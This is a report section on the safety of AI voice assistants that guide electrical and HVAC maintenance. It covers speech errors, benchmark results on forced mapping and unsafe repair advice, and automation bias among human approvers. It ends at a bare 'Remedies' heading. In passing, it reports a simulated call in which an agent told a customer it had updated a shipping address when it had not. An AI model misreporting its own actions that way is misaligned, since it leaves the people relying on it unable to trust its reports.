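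Language models can repair many speech recognition errors from context. In *RealWebAssist* (2025), noise raised the word error rate from 1.4% to 28.1%, yet the success rate of an assistant carrying out tasks on websites fell by only a further 1.9 points. On a website, the page rules out most mishearings. An assistant used on a roof has less context for catching them, because a breaker could plausibly be either on or off. Searching documents may also make recognition errors worse, since *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) reports that systems which retrieve documents in several steps amplify them.

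Sometimes the transcript shows no sign of an error. Two of the systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested dropped at least the last three words from 4 of 16 whispered recordings. That rate means little here because technicians don't whisper beside compressors, but a sentence such as "it's off, but the capacitor's still charged" would still read naturally without its second half. The smallest Whisper models in *FFASR* invented sentences during stretches of only noise.

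Voice assistants work less well for technicians with some accents. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, tested three voice agents on simulated customer service calls. On the retail calls, accents reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 10 percentage points, compared with 4 for noise. The drop from accents was 18 points for xAI's agent and 1 point for Google's. The accents were synthetic and the models date from around the turn of 2026, so current products may do better. The agents also misheard names and email addresses that callers spelled out, which is how a technician would give a model number. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found that models that transcribe individual sounds made the most errors with non-native speakers from Latin America and Asia living in the United States. Contractors should test an assistant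 with their own technicians' voices.

Another problem in these calls was speech meant for someone else. OpenAI's agent correctly ignored only 6% of the coughs, murmurs and side remarks that called for no reply. If two people are working on a roof, one might call "yeah, it's off" to the other about a different unit, and the assistant could mistake this for the answer to its own question.

### Delay, silence and distraction

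The agents that Ray and colleagues tested took between 0.9 and 1.15 seconds on average to react, which is fast enough for a question about a lock but too slow to stop a reaching hand. Even at a moderate 0.5 metres per second, a hand can cover about half a metre in that time, so a spoken warning has to come before the reach begins.

Network connections also drop in basements and plant rooms. Speech recognition can work offline, as the recogniser in *Oído* does on a five-dollar chip, but the language model and manuals are often on a distant server. A technician may mistake the assistant's silence for approval, so the safe rule is to treat the circuit as live when the assistant doesn't answer. After reconnecting, the assistant may also continue from an out-of-date record of the isolation.

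There is little evidence on whether voice guidance reduces distraction or adds to it. Khanna and Kour (2025), in *Human-centric Maintenance Process Through Integration of AI, Speech, and AR*, argue that handling documents and devices interrupts maintenance and adds to the mental load. They built a headset demonstrator that lets technicians log their work by speaking. It explores the potential of hands-free work but doesn't establish that technicians make fewer mistakes. The Kentucky investigators, by contrast, counted any sound from a phone as a distraction. A voice in the ear can also mask the click of a contactor, which a technician listens for when trying the controls. It would make sense for the assistant to stay silent whenever the technician's hands are near conductors that nobody has yet shown to be dead.

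### Read-back

Pilots and air traffic controllers catch misheard messages by having the listener repeat what they heard so the speaker can confirm or correct it. A voice assistant can do this in both directions, saying "you said breaker fourteen is off" and asking the technician to repeat "breaker fourteen" before going downstairs.

*Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) studies a more selective spoken check, in which software flags the words it probably got wrong and asks the speaker to repeat only those. This cut word errors by up to 24%. When the software was set so that 70% of the fragments it flagged were really wrong, it found only 10% to 49% of the errors, depending on the recordings. The method also assumes that the speaker can repeat the words in quieter conditions, so someone beside a compressor would have to walk away from it first.

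Safety-critical statements are few enough to read back every time. It also helps if the technician has to say "dead" or "live" instead of "off" or "not off", because losing one word then can't turn a warning into a confirmation. But read-back has no effect on the lower two rows of the table. A technician who switched off breaker 12 will confirm that they said breaker 12, even if it was the wrong breaker.

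### Cameras, networked meters and smart locks

The best reply from supporters of voice guidance is that these are the limits of a microphone, and an assistant could have better sensors. The useful questions about each sensor are what it can establish and what happens when it fails.

| Sensor | What it can establish | What it leaves open | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | The handle points to "off" and has a lock on it | Whether the label is right and every pole opened | A blocked view, or a model that describes what usually appears there |
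| Networked handheld meter | The meter measured zero volts at 2:14 p.m. | Where the probes were | A broken lead reads zero |
| Networked fixed meter | The voltage at its own terminals | Other supplies, stored charge, other parts of the cabinet | A loose lead reads zero |
| Smart lock | Somebody closed this lock at 2:10 p.m. | Whether it is on the right switch | With a flat battery, the last status may still be "locked" |

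By the reasoning in OSHA's 2012 letter, a smart lock or a fixed meter at the disconnect would be a redundant sign that the switch is open. The handheld meter is much more promising because a qualified person already has to use one for the test. Its log could show a live source, six zero readings and the live source again, and a spoken confirmation cannot provide that record. The meter also reads zero when its probes are held in the air, but a camera could show whether they were on the terminals. Together, the log and the footage would be far better evidence than any spoken answer.

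Physical controls would not have solved every problem in the Missouri case. A meter would have confirmed that the unit was live, but the technician had set it up that way himself. A camera would have helped only if the software had detected a wire under the cover screw.

The language model should not decide whether the readings are good enough. In one of the simulated calls, an agent told the customer it had updated a shipping address when it had not. Ordinary software can require the eight readings in the right order and treat the circuit as live if a value is missing or old. Defending spoken checks this way means accepting much of the argument for physical controls, since the protection comes from the meter and the fixed rule, and the voice is a convenient way to ask for the readings.

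### Old equipment and defeated interlocks

The strongest argument against relying on physical controls is that much equipment lacks them. NIOSH's *Technician Electrocuted While Performing Maintenance on a Walk-in Cooler in Virginia* describes a death in August 1991 at a restaurant whose cooler had no readily accessible disconnect, although the electrical code required one. The cooler was grounded only through the metal conduit around its wires, and a connection in the conduit had worked loose. Damaged insulation let one conductor arc to the metal. The thermostat apparently called for cooling while the technician was connecting a vacuum pump, the frame became live, and he was electrocuted when he touched it.

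NIOSH recommended a separate ground wire and ground-fault protection, which might have saved him. But these recommendations were for the people who install and own such coolers, and he had to work on this one as it was. In all three of these deaths from the 1990s, the ground was a physical control that had failed or had never worked, and the equipment's normal operation would not have revealed this.

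Retrofitting testers is slow and expensive. Panduit says customers have installed its testers in factories, data centres and electric vehicles, but the owner of a small rooftop unit has little reason to pay for one. Installing one also means working inside the cabinet.

People also bypass physical controls, sometimes for good reasons. A technician who needs to measure voltage at the contactor has to defeat the door interlock, which then gives no protection during the most dangerous part of the job. NIOSH says that good engineering controls don't make the work harder. If an interlock gets in the way of every diagnosis, technicians may tape over it permanently.

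A contractor can't rebuild its customers' equipment, but it can choose what its technicians carry. That could include locks that fit common disconnects, a tester and a portable live source for checking that it works, a discharge tool rated for drives, and insulating mats. Before the technician removes the cover, an assistant could help by asking where the disconnect is and what grounds the case. If the technician can't find a disconnect, as in Virginia, the work should wait until someone finds another way to cut the power.

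## How often AI guidance is wrong and whether the error shows

On old equipment without interlocks or mounted testers, a technician's safety depends heavily on how often an assistant's advice is wrong and whether the mistake is noticeable. An obvious mistake may waste only a few minutes, but a mistake that sounds like part of the manual may go unnoticed until someone touches a live wire.

These are the main errors that could come up on the fan motor job. The last column is a judgement of whether a qualified person would notice each error, and a trainee would probably notice fewer.

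| Error | Example | Could the technician notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented step | "Press the reset button on the capacitor", which has no such button | Usually, because the part isn't there, but an invented number is harder to spot |
| Real step in the wrong place | The technician mentions a second conduit, and the assistant moves on to disconnecting the motor | Rarely, because the step is in the manual |
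| Missing warning | The assistant goes from locking the switch to disconnecting the motor without discharging the capacitor | Only if they already know the warning |
| Wrong equipment variant | The assistant gives the discharge time for a run capacitor when the unit has a variable-speed drive | Sometimes, if the parts look different from the description |
| Failure to stop | The new motor runs, and the assistant recommends another check inside the cabinet | Often, unless the check sounds like ordinary caution |

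An AI assistant can give dangerous guidance by repeating real text without its context. In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Amazon's voice assistant Alexa for a challenge. Alexa told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a coin to the exposed prongs, an idea it had found on the web. Amazon said it had corrected the error. Any electrician would recognise the danger in that answer, but a wrong answer about a rooftop unit can be much less obvious.

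### A real step in the wrong place

Grounding is meant to keep a model from inventing steps. *DIAGFLOWBENCH* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tested what grounded models do when someone reports a problem that the procedure doesn't cover. Its 1,676 conversations are based on 50 troubleshooting flowcharts from a consumer manufacturer, for machinery such as conveyors and robots. In half of the conversations, the operator reports only what the flowchart covers. The other half repeat the same conversations but add messages about things it doesn't cover, such as a crack in a part.

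The researchers gave each of the ten models the whole flowchart and told it to name one next step at a time, to name none if the operator's report didn't match anything in the flowchart, and to stop at the end. They used the term "forced mapping" for cases where a model answered an unmatched report with a step from the flowchart that didn't fit.

| Model | Right next step | Stopped at the end | Invented a step | Forced mapping | Correctly named no step |
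|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.0% | 83.4% | 3.0% | 15.7% | 81.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 70.3% | 86.1% | 4.1% | 22.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.0% | 71.8% | 2.4% | 25.6% | 72.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.6% | 79.6% | 5.3% | 27.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 73.7% | 98.5% | 6.3% | 28.8% | 64.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.8% | 72.8% | 5.0% | 29.3% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 75.4% | 38.8% | 5.3% | 36.4% | 58.3% |
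| GPT-OSS 120B | 76.2% | 74.4% | 2.2% | 43.1% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 61.6% | 8.6% | 51.9% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 5.1% | 67.4% | 27.4% |

The last three columns cover only the messages that the flowchart had no answer for. The models invented a step in 2.2% to 8.6% of these cases, but in 15.7% to 67.4% they matched the message to a real step that did not fit it, which is called forced mapping. GPT-OSS 120B invented steps least often, yet its forced mapping rate was 43.1%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that its assistant rarely invents steps, even if the assistant gives bad advice in nearly half of the cases the flowchart doesn't cover.

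Grounding reduces invention because it gives the model real steps to choose from. But when a technician reports something the manual doesn't cover, the model can usually find a step that sounds close. Software that checks the answer against the manual will accept it, because the step is in the manual. If the assistant also gives a page reference, as Exelon's search tool does, the reference will be genuine. To catch the error, the software would have to check whether the manual calls for that step after what the technician last reported.

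The models did much better when a message was plainly off the subject. Llama 3.3 wrongly matched 0.3% of unrelated questions to a flowchart step, but 24.0% of reports about symptoms missing from the flowchart. For GPT-OSS 120B the figures were 0.6% and 59.2%. Gil de Avalle and colleagues attribute the difference to shared vocabulary. A technician on the roof who reports "a second conduit into the contactor compartment" is using the procedure's words, which may make the assistant more likely to treat the report as routine. Technicians who use the manual's wording could therefore be more exposed to this error than those who use their own.

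One of the unrelated questions asks where to find the updated lockout procedures. The benchmark marks the model's response correct if it declines or redirects the question, because the flowchart covers only fault-finding. An assistant that a contractor had loaded only with troubleshooting flowcharts would also decline or redirect the question, so the documents have to include the isolation steps too.

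Part of the problem is that the instructions require a model both to name the next step and to detect when there isn't one. The researchers therefore rewrote the prompt to make detection the only task, and tested it on the three models that had handled uncovered reports best. Forced mapping fell by 6.7 to 14.2 percentage points, but the models still gave a step that didn't fit for 9.0% to 11.6% of the reports. Better instructions alone probably wouldn't reduce that rate much further, because a working assistant also has to help with the repair.

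### Losing track and failing to stop

After making one of these errors, a model named the right step in response to the operator's next message only 1.0% to 9.1% of the time. The operators in these conversations follow a script whatever the model says, so a real technician who objected to the bad step might get the assistant to correct it.

Ash and Hu (2026), in *WIP*, describe this kind of correction in a case study of one engineering student who used GPT-4o to debug low-voltage circuits. GPT-4o gave him accurate wiring details, but in long conversations it lost or changed information he had already provided. A quick reminder usually fixed this, and he knew his own circuit well enough to give one. The same error during rooftop maintenance could produce guidance that doesn't account for the power being back on.

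Gil de Avalle and colleagues found that models varied most in their ability to stop, from 38.8% for GPT-4o Mini to 98.5% for Qwen3 235B. Some of these failures may come from the scoring. The software counted a model as having stopped only if its answer matched no step in the flowchart, and a very small overlap in wording was enough for a match. A model that correctly announced the end but mentioned the last step could therefore have been marked wrong. Still, if an assistant does keep suggesting checks after the new motor is running, each check could lead the technician to open a live cabinet again.

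The flowchart tests have other limits. A language model wrote the operators' messages, and all the flowcharts came from one manufacturer. Another model classified the answers to uncovered reports. It mostly agreed with human annotators, and the researchers estimate that its mistakes would change any model's forced mapping rate by at most 8.7 points. Every tested model was also given the right flowchart, whereas a product that has to search for the flowchart can also find the wrong one.

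The panel did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But newer or larger models within the panel were not reliably better. For example, Llama 3.3 handled uncovered reports better than both of the newer Llama 4 models. A contractor would therefore need results for the model it is buying.

### Correct answers that leave out the danger

An answer can describe the right repair and still lead to injury. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in English and Bangla on 991 questions from Reddit about phones, computers and data recovery. A repair expert wrote a reference solution for each question, and a second expert checked it. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and practicality, and marked each one as safe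 or unsafe.

Here are the results for the 53 English questions about computer batteries and charging:

| Model | Correctness | Completeness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 91% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.6 | 2.9 | 83% |
| Claude 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 51% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 28% |

Qwen 3.6 was almost as correct as GPT-5.4 but gave far fewer safe answers. Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest on correctness and completeness, yet 83% of its answers were safe. Across all 11,892 answers in the study, the correlation between correctness and safety was only 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. A contractor that chose an assistant by its accuracy would therefore learn very little about its safety.

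Phone repair had the worst safety scores. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 gave safe answers to fewer than a quarter of the phone questions. Rahman and colleagues found that Claude 4.6's unsafe answers had too few warnings about hazards such as batteries, liquid damage and power faults. Some of GPT-5.4's answers described dangerous battery work without indicating where an amateur should stop.

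The prompt may have made this worse, since it asked for one concise, practical paragraph and did not mention safety. Warnings are easy to cut when an answer has to be short. Voice assistants are likely to have similar instructions, because people don't want to listen to long warnings while they work. Some answers may also have counted as safe because they said very little. For example, telling an electrician to call an electrician would be safe but unhelpful.

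The scoring deserves some doubt. The judge was given the expert's solution only when scoring correctness, so it rated safety without a reference for what an expert would have warned about. Correctness had a correlation of only 0.17 with completeness, while practicality and safety had a correlation of 0.63. Some of the gap between correctness and safety could therefore come from giving the judge different information for each score. The judge is also from the same family as GPT-5.4, the model with the highest scores, and may have favoured it.

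These were single answers about phones and computers, so they don't show how an assistant would handle a long repair on a rooftop unit. The judge assessed whether each answer was safe for a non-expert, so it rejected some advice that a qualified technician could safely follow. But the problem probably carries over to HVAC work. An assistant could correctly explain how to replace a drive's capacitors but leave out the wait for them to discharge, and its score for technical correctness might hardly change.

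### The same advice for opposite readings

*DiagnosticIQ* is closer to HVAC work, since 58% of its 6,690 multiple-choice questions concern air-handling units. The questions are based on 118 rules that engineers wrote for monitoring equipment. A typical question describes the equipment and the sensor readings that triggered an alert, then asks which maintenance action fits. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 29 models, averaging 73.6% across equipment types, but its lead over GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was small enough to be due to chance.

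The 73.6% average is well above the 45% that the practitioners mentioned earlier averaged on 40 questions, but it comes from the full set of questions, so the two aren't directly comparable. Leading models also correctly answered 10 of the 12 questions that every practitioner got wrong. On this evidence, an assistant could help a technician who doesn't know what to inspect next. At work, though, a practitioner can also look at the equipment before deciding.

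The models' scores fell when the researchers changed the questions:

| Change to the questions | Result |
|---|---|
| Ten possible answers instead of four | Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 73.6% to 59.8% |
| New wording and order, with ten possible answers | Claude Opus 4.6 was right on both versions of a question only 48% of the time |
| Readings in ordinary prose instead of symbols | 17 models lost an average of 4.2 percentage points |
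| "Above" and "below" swapped, so that the original action no longer fitted | Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the original action 63% of the time |

Some of the drop with ten options occurs because a random guess is less likely to be right. If the model could answer about 65% of the questions and picked at random on the rest, it would score 74% with four options and 68% with ten. It scored about 60% with ten, so the extra options probably led it to wrong answers on some questions it had seemed able to answer. A technician doesn't give the assistant a list of options, so neither score would apply directly to field use.

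The swapped readings are the most worrying result for maintenance. A reading that should have been above a limit was changed to fall below it, and the correct answer was "None of the above". None of the eight models tested chose that answer more than 24% of the time. The models seem to have matched the question to a familiar type of problem without accounting for whether the reading was above or below the limit. Speech recognition can cause the same error by dropping a "not", but here the models had the exact text. A technician who reports low pressure could therefore get the advice for high pressure, even if every word is transcribed correctly.

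An assistant also needs a description of the equipment, because removing it in the tests lowered the accuracy of three models by 8.6% to 10.2%. Results also differed greatly between types of equipment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 85% on boilers, but below 35% on pumps and cooling towers when there were ten options. The average score would therefore badly mislead a contractor that mainly services cooling towers.

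### Calculations that run and are still wrong

Technicians and their supervisors can also ask AI to write a small program, such as one that calculates a discharge time. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) tested this for construction safety. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in plain language and leaving the code to the AI. Uddin had a language model write 150 requests in the style of a safety manager, a foreman or a worker. Three small models then wrote a program for each request, for tasks such as checking the load on a scaffold or deciding whether a trench needs support.

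Of the 450 programs, 384 ran without crashing, but 174 of those (45.3%) contained incorrect safety logic, with no error message to warn the user. GPT-4o Mini's programs were the most likely to run, at 94.7%, but 56.3% of the ones that ran were wrong. Someone who tried such a program once and saw it run could easily trust it.

Uddin reports that 64.7% of the programs for the safety manager also filled in numbers the user had left out, as did 87.3% of those for the worker, whose requests deliberately omitted important details. Both rates are probably inflated, because the models were told to insert realistic test values for anything missing. The percentages are also less certain because the paper's scoring table defines this measure the opposite way from the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the scoring. Two software developers largely agreed with it on a sample of 90 programs, but Uddin does not describe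 them as safety specialists.

A number the program fills in for a missing input could be very dangerous when someone is discharging a drive. Suppose a technician asks how long to hold a 20,000-ohm resistor across a drive's 650-volt bus but forgets to give the capacitance. The program assumes 45 microfarads, a reasonable value for a fan motor's run capacitor, and displays 2.3 seconds. The 2,000-microfarad bus described earlier would need 103 seconds and would still hold about 614 volts after 2.3 seconds. Because the formula would be correct and the program would run normally, the technician would have no reason to suspect the answer unless the program also displayed the assumed capacitance.

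The three models in this study are small and now old, and stronger ones would probably make fewer mistakes. A contractor can avoid much of the risk by having someone write and check one calculator, instead of letting each technician generate a new one. The calculator should return no answer when a value is missing.

### Twelve steps in a row

A small error rate per step adds up over a whole job. Suppose an assistant gets each step right 85% of the time, like the best model in the flowchart tests, and its errors are independent of each other. For a job with twelve steps, the chance that all of them are right is

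0.85¹² ≈ 0.14

or about 14%. To have a 90% chance of getting through all twelve without an error, the assistant would need to be right about 99.1% of the time on each step.

Many wrong steps in fault-finding only waste time, such as checking a thermostat that works, so the 86% figure is not an injury rate. Even a dangerous step causes no injury if the technician notices it, or if the right switch is locked and the equipment is dead. But which steps are wrong matters more than how many, because an assistant that gets eleven steps right and omits the discharge could still cause a serious injury.

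The 14% isn't a forecast for any particular product either. Errors tend to cluster, as the poor recovery in the flowchart tests suggests. In the extreme case, an assistant with the same average accuracy would get everything right on 85% of jobs and everything wrong on the other 15%. A real assistant with that average would probably complete between 14% and 85% of its jobs without an error. A well-designed product may also use ordinary software to read out the lockout sequence in a fixed order, so the language model never chooses those steps.

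People's errors add up in the same way. In the simulated surgical emergencies mentioned earlier, teams missed 6% of critical steps with a checklist and 23% without one. If those omissions were independent, a team would complete twelve steps without missing any about 48% of the time with the checklist and 4% without it. These figures can't show whether a person or an assistant is safer, because missing a step in an operating room is different from choosing the wrong one in a flowchart. But they do show that comparing an assistant with a technician who never makes mistakes would be unfair.

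There is less evidence on how often human experts give wrong repair advice. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the second expert revised 31 of the 991 written solutions, or about 3%, mostly to make the steps clearer or more detailed. This may understate how often experts disagree, because the reviewer started from a finished answer. Comfort Systems USA has given no score for the people on its telephone hotline, so contractors can't tell whether the 60–70% score of its assistant, Mark, is better or worse than the help their technicians already get.

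## Whether the person who approves catches the errors

Draft and approve works only if the approver notices the AI's errors, some of which may be hard even for a qualified person to see. Psychologists were studying how people check machines long before language models existed, and they describe two related problems. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, as when an approver trusts the draft over the building's drawing. Complacency is a lapse of attention while supervising a machine that usually works, as when an approver signs after reading only the title.

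### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine left out

Following a machine's wrong advice is an error of commission, and missing a problem because the machine did not mention it is an error of omission. Suppose a draft for the rooftop unit with two supplies lists breaker 12 for the outlet, when breaker 14 feeds it. An approver who accepts the draft makes an error of commission. Signing a draft that leaves out the outlet is an error of omission, which is harder to avoid because there is nothing on the page to question.

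In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both kinds with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had a software aid that announced the events. Skitka told this group that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

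The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%.

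But the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 without it. This makes the choice difficult for a contractor, because an AI tool could improve the average procedure while making the people who approve procedures more likely to miss a live wire that nobody mentioned.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why supervising a reliable machine is difficult, using the example of operators in automated industrial plants, whose remaining job was to watch for faults. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring a system properly once it had worked acceptably for a long time. She warned that making them keep a log would not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing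 what they are. An approver could likewise tick "energy sources checked" on a form without noticing whether they had been.

An approver reading a document has more to do than an operator watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply. Competing work is probably the bigger problem. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. This describes a supervisor who approves job plans while answering the phone, or a technician who answers a voice assistant while holding a fan motor.

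### Experiments with doctors

Many of the recent experiments on checking a language model's output involve doctors, who, like an approver, know the subject and answer for the result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 real cases, each from a short description and a scan. One group worked alone. The others saw an answer from GPT-4, an older model, as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the model's mistakes in.

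| Format of the answer | Cases in which GPT-4's first answer was wrong | Radiologists' answers that repeated the error |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5 of 20 | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 7 of 20 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning rejected about 70% of its wrong answers, compared with 20–37% when they saw the list. The range depends on whether the model's explanation was also wrong. The group that saw the reasoning also had the highest overall accuracy, 12.2 percentage points above the radiologists who worked alone.

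This is the clearest sign here that a change of design can help people reject errors, but the reasoning may not be the cause. People shown only a diagnosis did about as well when the answer was wrong, and the formats were wrong on different numbers of cases, so the groups weren't judging the same set of errors. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage. It seems safer to conclude that a ranked list is risky. An electrician given five likely places for a second disconnect might settle on the first.

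*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a system that listens to a conversation, which is closer to a voice assistant's situation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with software playing the patient. In a random selection of these, an assistant followed the conversation and showed possible diagnoses on the screen. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included a correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The research team included someone from the company that makes the system.

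When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors made the same mistake in 55.8% of the consultations where they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of those where it was hidden from them. The difference could be due to chance. Much of the agreement therefore arose because the doctors and the assistant found the same cases hard, rather than because the doctors deferred to it.

Approvers may make the same mistake as the model. An electrician who has never seen a rooftop unit with a second supply may assume there is only one, and would then approve the draft on their own judgment.

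A person and a machine together sometimes do worse than the machine alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases. Doctors who could use a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only the usual reference sources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

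This trial is a better argument against having somebody approve drafts at a desk than against human approval in general. The written cases contained all the information the model needed, but a model drafting a lockout procedure lacks information about which breaker feeds the outlet. The electrician's advantage comes from inspecting the unit, which a written test doesn't allow.

Reviewers can also spoil correct work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 67 of 560 assessments made with AI support, they changed their initial judgement to agree with the AI, which corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560), but the 560 include the cases in which the AI was right, so the experts must have accepted a higher share of its wrong advice.

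Some evidence also suggests that the problem is smaller in ordinary work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their real jobs. In a real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors who received a chatbot's assessment wrote notes that a classifier could not distinguish from those of other doctors. They apparently didn't copy the chatbot, but this doesn't show that they would have caught its errors.

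The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. A contractor therefore can't apply a detection rate from radiology to lockout drafts.

### How many wrong procedures get through

The number of dangerous drafts that reach technicians depends on how many the AI produces and how many the approver stops:

harmful errors released = drafts × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

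If AI drafts 1,000 procedures and 2% are seriously wrong, there are 20 to catch. An approver who detects 90% of them releases 2, and one who detects half releases 10. Now suppose the contractor buys a better model:

| Drafts seriously wrong, out of 1,000 | Detection rate | Wrong procedures released |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 2 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
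| 2 | 0% | 2 |

The better model halves the errors, but if the approver relaxes and detection slips from 90% to 80%, technicians still get two wrong procedures. If detection falls to 50%, they get five. The benefit disappears when the share of errors that the approver misses grows by the same factor as the error rate shrinks. Relaxing can do more harm when the approver was careful to begin with, because someone who already misses half the errors can at most double that share.

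The last row shows that if a model made serious errors in only 0.2% of drafts, the contractor could stop checking them and release no more wrong procedures than a careful approver does with the first model. But the contractor would have to know that the error rate was that low on its own equipment, and finding out would mean checking a great many drafts.

People may check less as errors become rarer. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error, an approver who handles five drafts a week would see one about every ten weeks. At 0.5%, it would be about every 40 weeks. The approver may also never learn about a missed error, because a technician can work for years from a procedure that omits a power supply without touching the wire it leaves live.

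*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this effect, though in an AI reviewer. A language model checked drafts written by other AIs for a single wrong figure, and the experimenters told it truthfully how common errors were. It looked up 2.2 more figures each time the error rate rose by a factor of about 2.7. In a separate test, it caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

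Those results suggest roughly what would happen if a reviewer made three lookups per draft and a better drafting model then cut the error rate by 60%. The reviewer would drop to about one lookup and detect 32% of the errors instead of 48%. The number of errors released would therefore fall by about 48% instead of 60%, so roughly a fifth of the improvement would be lost. Reviewers might relax more or less than this, which the experiment was not designed to measure.

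The basic formula also leaves out correct drafts that a reviewer wrongly changes, like the 38 tissue assessments. If the approver detects 90% of the 20 errors but wrongly changes one correct draft in 200, the 980 correct drafts yield about 5 new errors, in addition to the 2 the approver missed. Not all of those changes would be dangerous, but a contractor should still have somebody check the approver's corrections, especially a change to a breaker number that nobody has tested.

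### The novice and the expert

Trainees have the most to gain from guidance but are the least able to judge it. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* calls this a paradox, because people can reliably avoid being misled only if they already know the right answer. Experience does help. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

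| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a manager who watched only those cases could not have told the novices from the experts. When the suggestions were wrong, the experts did more than twice as well as the novices but still got over half of those mammograms wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also found that more training protected people strongly, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

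Approval means very little when it comes from a trainee who only carries out spoken steps. Bainbridge objected to having a computer instruct an operator who acts only as a "transducer", a part that turns one signal into another, because the computer could drive a more reliable part directly. No such part exists for replacing a fan motor, so contractors will be tempted to use a trainee. If the trainee says yes to each step, the log will record approvals from someone who didn't know enough to have a good reason to refuse any of them.

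Experts can judge a draft, but they may not read it closely. Someone who has approved 300 good procedures has good reason to expect the next to be good. Their skill may also fade. Bainbridge pointed out that people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and develop it by doing the work and seeing the results. An electrician who approves procedures but no longer writes them gets less of this practice. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Many experienced technicians are about to retire, and the trades could face the same problem if trainees never trace a circuit and write the procedure themselves.

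Working on a roof makes checking harder. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the AI's advice led experts to abandon a correct judgement about 7% of the time, with or without time pressure, but under time pressure their estimates then appeared to be further from the truth. None of these experiments tested heat or height, but both probably reduce checking, since a technician who is trying not to fall has less attention for the next instruction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. If verifying a step means climbing down two floors to look at a breaker panel, many technicians will accept the assistant's instruction without checking.

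### Remedies

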